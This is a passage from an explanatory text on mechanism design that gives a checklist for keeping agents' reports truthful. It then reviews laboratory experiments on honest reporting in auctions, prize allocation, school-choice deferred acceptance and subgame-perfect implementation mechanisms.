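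The seller could instead use the corrected menu prices for Ann and Bea, charging Ann 6 if Bea reports a high value and 2 if Bea reports a low one. The ex post constraints then hold, so Ann's beliefs about Bea don't matter. The seller earns 3.25 if the values match 75 per cent of the time and 3.10 if they match 70 per cent of the time. The seller gives up 0.75 when the estimate is right and gains 0.30 when it is off by five percentage points.

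An ex post participation constraint also protects the seller from buyers who try to back out. Akbarpour and Li note that some auctions may need this constraint because a party who loses money will try to annul the contract. They also find that the bets are not credible in a static mechanism, since an operator can misreport what the other bidder said.

A designer who also doubts that the other agents will be honest needs dominant-strategy constraints. Schummer and Velez point out that if honesty is strictly dominant, meaning that every lie leaves the agent worse off, every sequential equilibrium leads to the truthful outcome, whatever the agents believe.

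### Checks to run, in order

1. At each information set, list the reports that pay the agent as much as the truth, and see whether any of them changes someone else's payoff. If one does, hide earlier reports, change the rule or pay for a margin.
2. If agents hear earlier reports, swap types between possible combinations. If a swap produces an impossible combination, look for an honest report that a later agent could misread.
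3. Look for other equilibria, starting with those in which everyone sends the same report or later agents give up. Compare what they pay with what honesty pays.
4. Estimate what honesty costs each agent and what she could gain elsewhere by lying. Add that margin to her constraints and solve for the payments again.
5. Find every point at which an agent may hear nothing more before the outcome. Check that the operator could not charge her a different price without her noticing.
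6. Change each probability by a few percentage points and recalculate the constraints. Where one fails, add slack or replace it with an ex post constraint, and work out the cost.

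## What people do in laboratory tests

Agents may still report falsely in a mechanism that passes all these checks, because they may not work out which report is best for them. Laboratory experiments measure how often this happens. The experimenter privately tells each subject how much money each outcome is worth to them, so the experimenter knows which reports are false.

### Sealed and step-by-step versions of the same rule

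Bidding one's true value is the best strategy in a sealed second-price auction whatever the other bidders do, so wrong beliefs about them cannot explain why subjects still submit false bids. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, attributes these bids to difficulty with reasoning case by case. To see that she should bid her value of $10, a bidder has to think, "If a bid of $11 would win the item at $8, a bid of $10 would too." A bidder who cannot do this knows only the range of results that each bid might bring. She therefore cannot tell the auction from one in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, where bidding above her value can be a best reply.

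A bidder who knows only the range of results each strategy can produce can still check whether a strategy is obviously dominant, because the check compares only the worst result of following the strategy with the best result of departing from it. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent with only this knowledge can recognise it as dominant.

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction, and the other half played ten rounds of an ascending auction. Each group then played ten rounds of a less familiar version, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 and paid the second-highest bid plus that amount.

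Finally, the groups divided four cash prizes over ten rounds, in a random order of priority. In one format, subjects submitted ranked lists and a computer gave each subject their highest-ranked prize still available. In the other, subjects took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Honesty is dominant in all six formats but obviously dominant only in the step-by-step ones.

| Measure of error | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Step by step |
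|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, average error in the price | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, average error in the price | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes, games with the wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. An honest winner could expect to make only about $4 per auction, so the early errors in the sealed format were twice the expected profit.

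The most common mistake in the ranked lists was to swap the two best prizes. The swap changes a subject's prize only when both are still available, and then she gets the second-best prize instead of the best. It therefore doesn't protect her from getting the third prize, although it can look like insurance against that.

Li later ran the prize game only once, with 404 new subjects and stakes twelve times as high. The outcome was wrong in 40 per cent of games where subjects submitted lists and 8 per cent of games where they picked. Higher stakes did not make the lists noticeably more accurate. Subjects who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

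### Live play and feedback

In an ascending auction, unlike a sealed one, bidders decide live, watch the price rise, and see how many rivals remain. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, separated these features in an experiment with 340 subjects in Berlin. They repeated Li's two standard auctions with the same randomly drawn values and added three formats in between.

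In two of the new formats, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a price clock rise, with each bidder dropping out automatically when the price reached her bid. Nobody could act while the clock ran, so truthful bidding was no more obviously dominant than in an ordinary sealed-bid auction. In the other new format, subjects bid live as the clock rose but could not see how many rivals were left.

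After the first three rounds, the total reduction in bidding errors between the sealed and the ascending auction broke down as follows.

| Change to the format | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Replay the sealed bids on a rising clock | About 50% |
| Let subjects bid live | 12% (not statistically significant) |
| Show live bidders how many rivals remain | Almost 40% |

Live bidding contributed the least, even though it is the only one of these changes that makes honesty obviously dominant. Showing the number of remaining rivals helped a great deal, although that number should not matter to a bidder who knows her own value. The replay mainly stopped people from learning to overbid. In the ordinary sealed auction, about 40 per cent of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, compared with less than 20 per cent in every other format.

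Live bidding did help in the first round, when its bids were off by €6 to €10 on average, compared with €12 to €15 in the sealed formats. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch estimate that this advantage was only as large as the improvement from one or two rounds of practice. For a mechanism that people use every week, a designer could therefore keep sealed reports and improve how the results are shown.

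Li's single round of the prize game is better evidence about mechanisms that people use once. Subjects had no earlier results to learn from, so feedback cannot explain the gap between 40 and 8 per cent. However, picking the largest of the remaining prizes takes almost no strategic thought, and few real mechanisms can make the task that easy.

The uniform rule, which rations a good by capping or raising everyone's share, gives a similar ranking. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) compared the simultaneous version with three alternatives. Non-binding feedback during the reporting period greatly improved performance. Asking agents in sequence improved it modestly, even though honesty is then no longer a dominant strategy and, as Schummer and Velez found, untruthful equilibria are possible in theory. A mechanism that makes honesty obviously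 dominant did not improve performance.

### Applying to schools one at a time

Many school systems use *deferred acceptance*. Each student applies to her favourite school, and each school provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and this continues until no one has another application to make. Usually students submit a ranking and a computer carries out the steps. Ranking schools honestly is then a dominant strategy.

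Lanari Bo and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, had subjects apply to colleges themselves, one at a time. In one version, students learned only whether a college had provisionally accepted them. In another, they also saw each college's current admission cut-off. Honest play is an equilibrium in these formats but not a dominant strategy, so the theoretical case for it is weaker than when students submit rankings. Even so, significantly more subjects played honestly than when they submitted rankings. Lanari Bo and Hakimov associate the improvement with the feedback students received between applications.

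More of the outcomes were also *stable*, meaning that no student and college both preferred each other to their own matches. Stability is a useful measure because experimenters can compare final matches directly, while honesty is hard to compare across formats. In *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020), for example, a subject who submits a list counts as truthful only if she ranks all eight objects correctly. A subject who chooses step by step makes only the choices that come up, so some of her mistakes may go unobserved.

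*Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice* (Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz, 2019) reports a smaller effect. Students followed their true order of preference only slightly more often when they applied step by step than when they submitted rankings. Asking people in turn therefore does not guarantee a large gain in truth-telling, even under the same basic rule.

Klijn and colleagues also tested a version in which schools make the offers. Students who answered offers one at a time followed their true ranking of the schools but turned down those near the bottom of it. Under this rule, refusing an acceptable school can get a student into a better one. Suppose Ann prefers school X and Bea prefers school Y, but X ranks Bea first and Y ranks Ann first. If both students accept their first offers, each ends up at her second choice. If Ann refuses Y, it makes an offer to Bea, who leaves X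 for it. X then makes an offer to Ann, and both students get their first choice.

### Penalties that depend on backward reasoning

In the tests so far, subjects could do well without predicting one another's reasoning. Moore and Repullo (1988) proposed mechanisms that rely on such predictions. They showed that when the parties know the relevant facts but an outsider does not, a mechanism with at most three stages can implement almost any rule in many economic settings. One party makes a statement, another can challenge it, and a final choice between two options reveals who was right.

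Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a version with one buyer and one seller. An item is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, both of them know which, and the price is meant to be half the value. The mechanism works as follows:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If the seller accepts this, she pays 35 or 10.
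2. If the seller challenges the announcement, the buyer pays a fine of 25. She can then buy the item for 75 if she said "high" or 25 if she said "low".
3. If she buys, the seller receives the price and her fine. If she refuses, nobody gets the item and the seller also pays 25.

Working back from the last step, a buyer who falsely said "low" accepts the offer, because the item is worth 70 and costs her only 25 more. An honest buyer refuses, because the new price exceeds the item's value. The seller should therefore challenge lies and nothing else. When the value is 70, the payoffs are:

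| Buyer's announcement | Seller accepts | Seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | Buyer 35, seller 35 | Buyer −25, seller −25 |
| "Low" | Buyer 60, seller 10 | Buyer 20, seller 50 |

In the experiment, 348 students at the University of Melbourne played 20 rounds with changing partners. In the ten rounds where both sides knew the value for certain, buyers with a high-value item lied 30.8 per cent of the time.

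The later stages worked almost exactly as intended. Sellers challenged 93.4 per cent of lies and only 4.1 per cent of honest "high" announcements, and buyers caught lying accepted the new offer more than 90 per cent of the time. At those challenge rates, buyers earned about 33 points on average by telling the truth and about 23 by lying.

Buyers lied because they expected sellers to behave worse than they did. In a follow-up with 90 subjects, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers for accurate predictions:

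| Chance of a challenge | Buyers' average prediction | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| After an honest "high" | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| After a false "low" | 58.7% | 85.0% |

A buyer with these average predictions would expect about 17 points from honesty and 37 from lying. Even among buyers who told the truth, 73 per cent of the predictions implied that lying would have earned more points. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore came from a preference for telling the truth rather than from the penalties. A buyer who always lied never found out that sellers rarely challenge honest announcements, so she could not correct her predictions from experience.

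Sellers in this experiment had little reason to fear revenge. A buyer caught lying would have had to give up 45 points to take 75 from the seller, or 60 cents for each dollar of damage. Aghion and colleagues chose these payoffs deliberately, citing estimates from a related experiment that buyers would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money after a justified challenge.

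When revenge is cheaper, it can make the mechanism fail. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoked buyers to retaliate against justified challenges. Suppose a buyer caught lying can cost the seller 40 by giving up 10. Many angry buyers would do so, and a seller who expects this won't challenge the lie. Fehr and colleagues added the desire for revenge to the theory and used the revised theory to design another mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling. A designer can do the same by adding the satisfaction of revenge to the buyer's payoff from retaliating, then solving the earlier stages again.

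Longer chains of reasoning also cause problems. Aghion and colleagues report that Sefton and Yavas tested mechanisms with 4, 8 and 12 stages in 1996. The 4-stage mechanism performed best, even though only the 8- and 12-stage mechanisms gave subjects the right incentives.

### Noisy signals about a common fact

The auction subjects knew exactly what an item was worth to them, so they did not need Bayes' rule to choose a bid. Agents who report signals about an unknown fact, such as the quality of a product, often have to infer what others have seen. Aghion and colleagues tested this kind of inference in the other ten rounds of their experiment, in which the buyer and seller each saw a separate signal of the item's value that was right 95 or 90 per cent of the time.

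Even this small amount of noise eliminates the theory's equilibrium in which both sides are honest. Suppose a buyer sees a low signal, honestly announces "low" and faces a challenge. If she thinks the seller challenges only after a high signal, the two signals cancel out and the item is worth 45 on average, so she should accept the offer at 25. But a seller who foresees this gains by challenging her after either signal.

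| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who say "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a low signal who challenge "low" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyers with a low signal who accept the offer after saying "low" | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

The results in the last two rows move in the direction Bayesian reasoning predicts. The first row is harder to explain by incentives alone, because sellers with high signals still challenged more than 85 per cent of "low" announcements, which made lying unprofitable. In the equilibrium Aghion and colleagues calculate for purely selfish players who randomise, buyers with high signals never lie. Buyers in the experiment again overestimated how often honest announcements would be challenged, and noise made them more hopeful of getting away with a lie. In a further test with 82 subjects, signals that were wrong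 1 per cent of the time produced about as many lies as those wrong 5 per cent of the time.

Simplifying the rules reduced lying both with and without noise. Aghion and colleagues ran sessions with another 82 subjects in which sellers could not challenge a "high" announcement, so an honest buyer with a high signal was safe from challenge. In the second half of these sessions, the share of lies fell to 7.1 per cent without noise but only to 27.0 per cent with 10 per cent noise. A simpler format can thus remove most of the lying when people know the facts, as it did in Li's prize game, but still leave much of it when they have only signals.

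These sessions involved two people and one announcement. Buyer 5 in the adviser's queue has to work out what to infer from four purchases, what two hidden reports might have been, and how the adviser would use those reports. Aghion and colleagues' experiment does not test such long chains of inference, and the auction and prize experiments do not require them.
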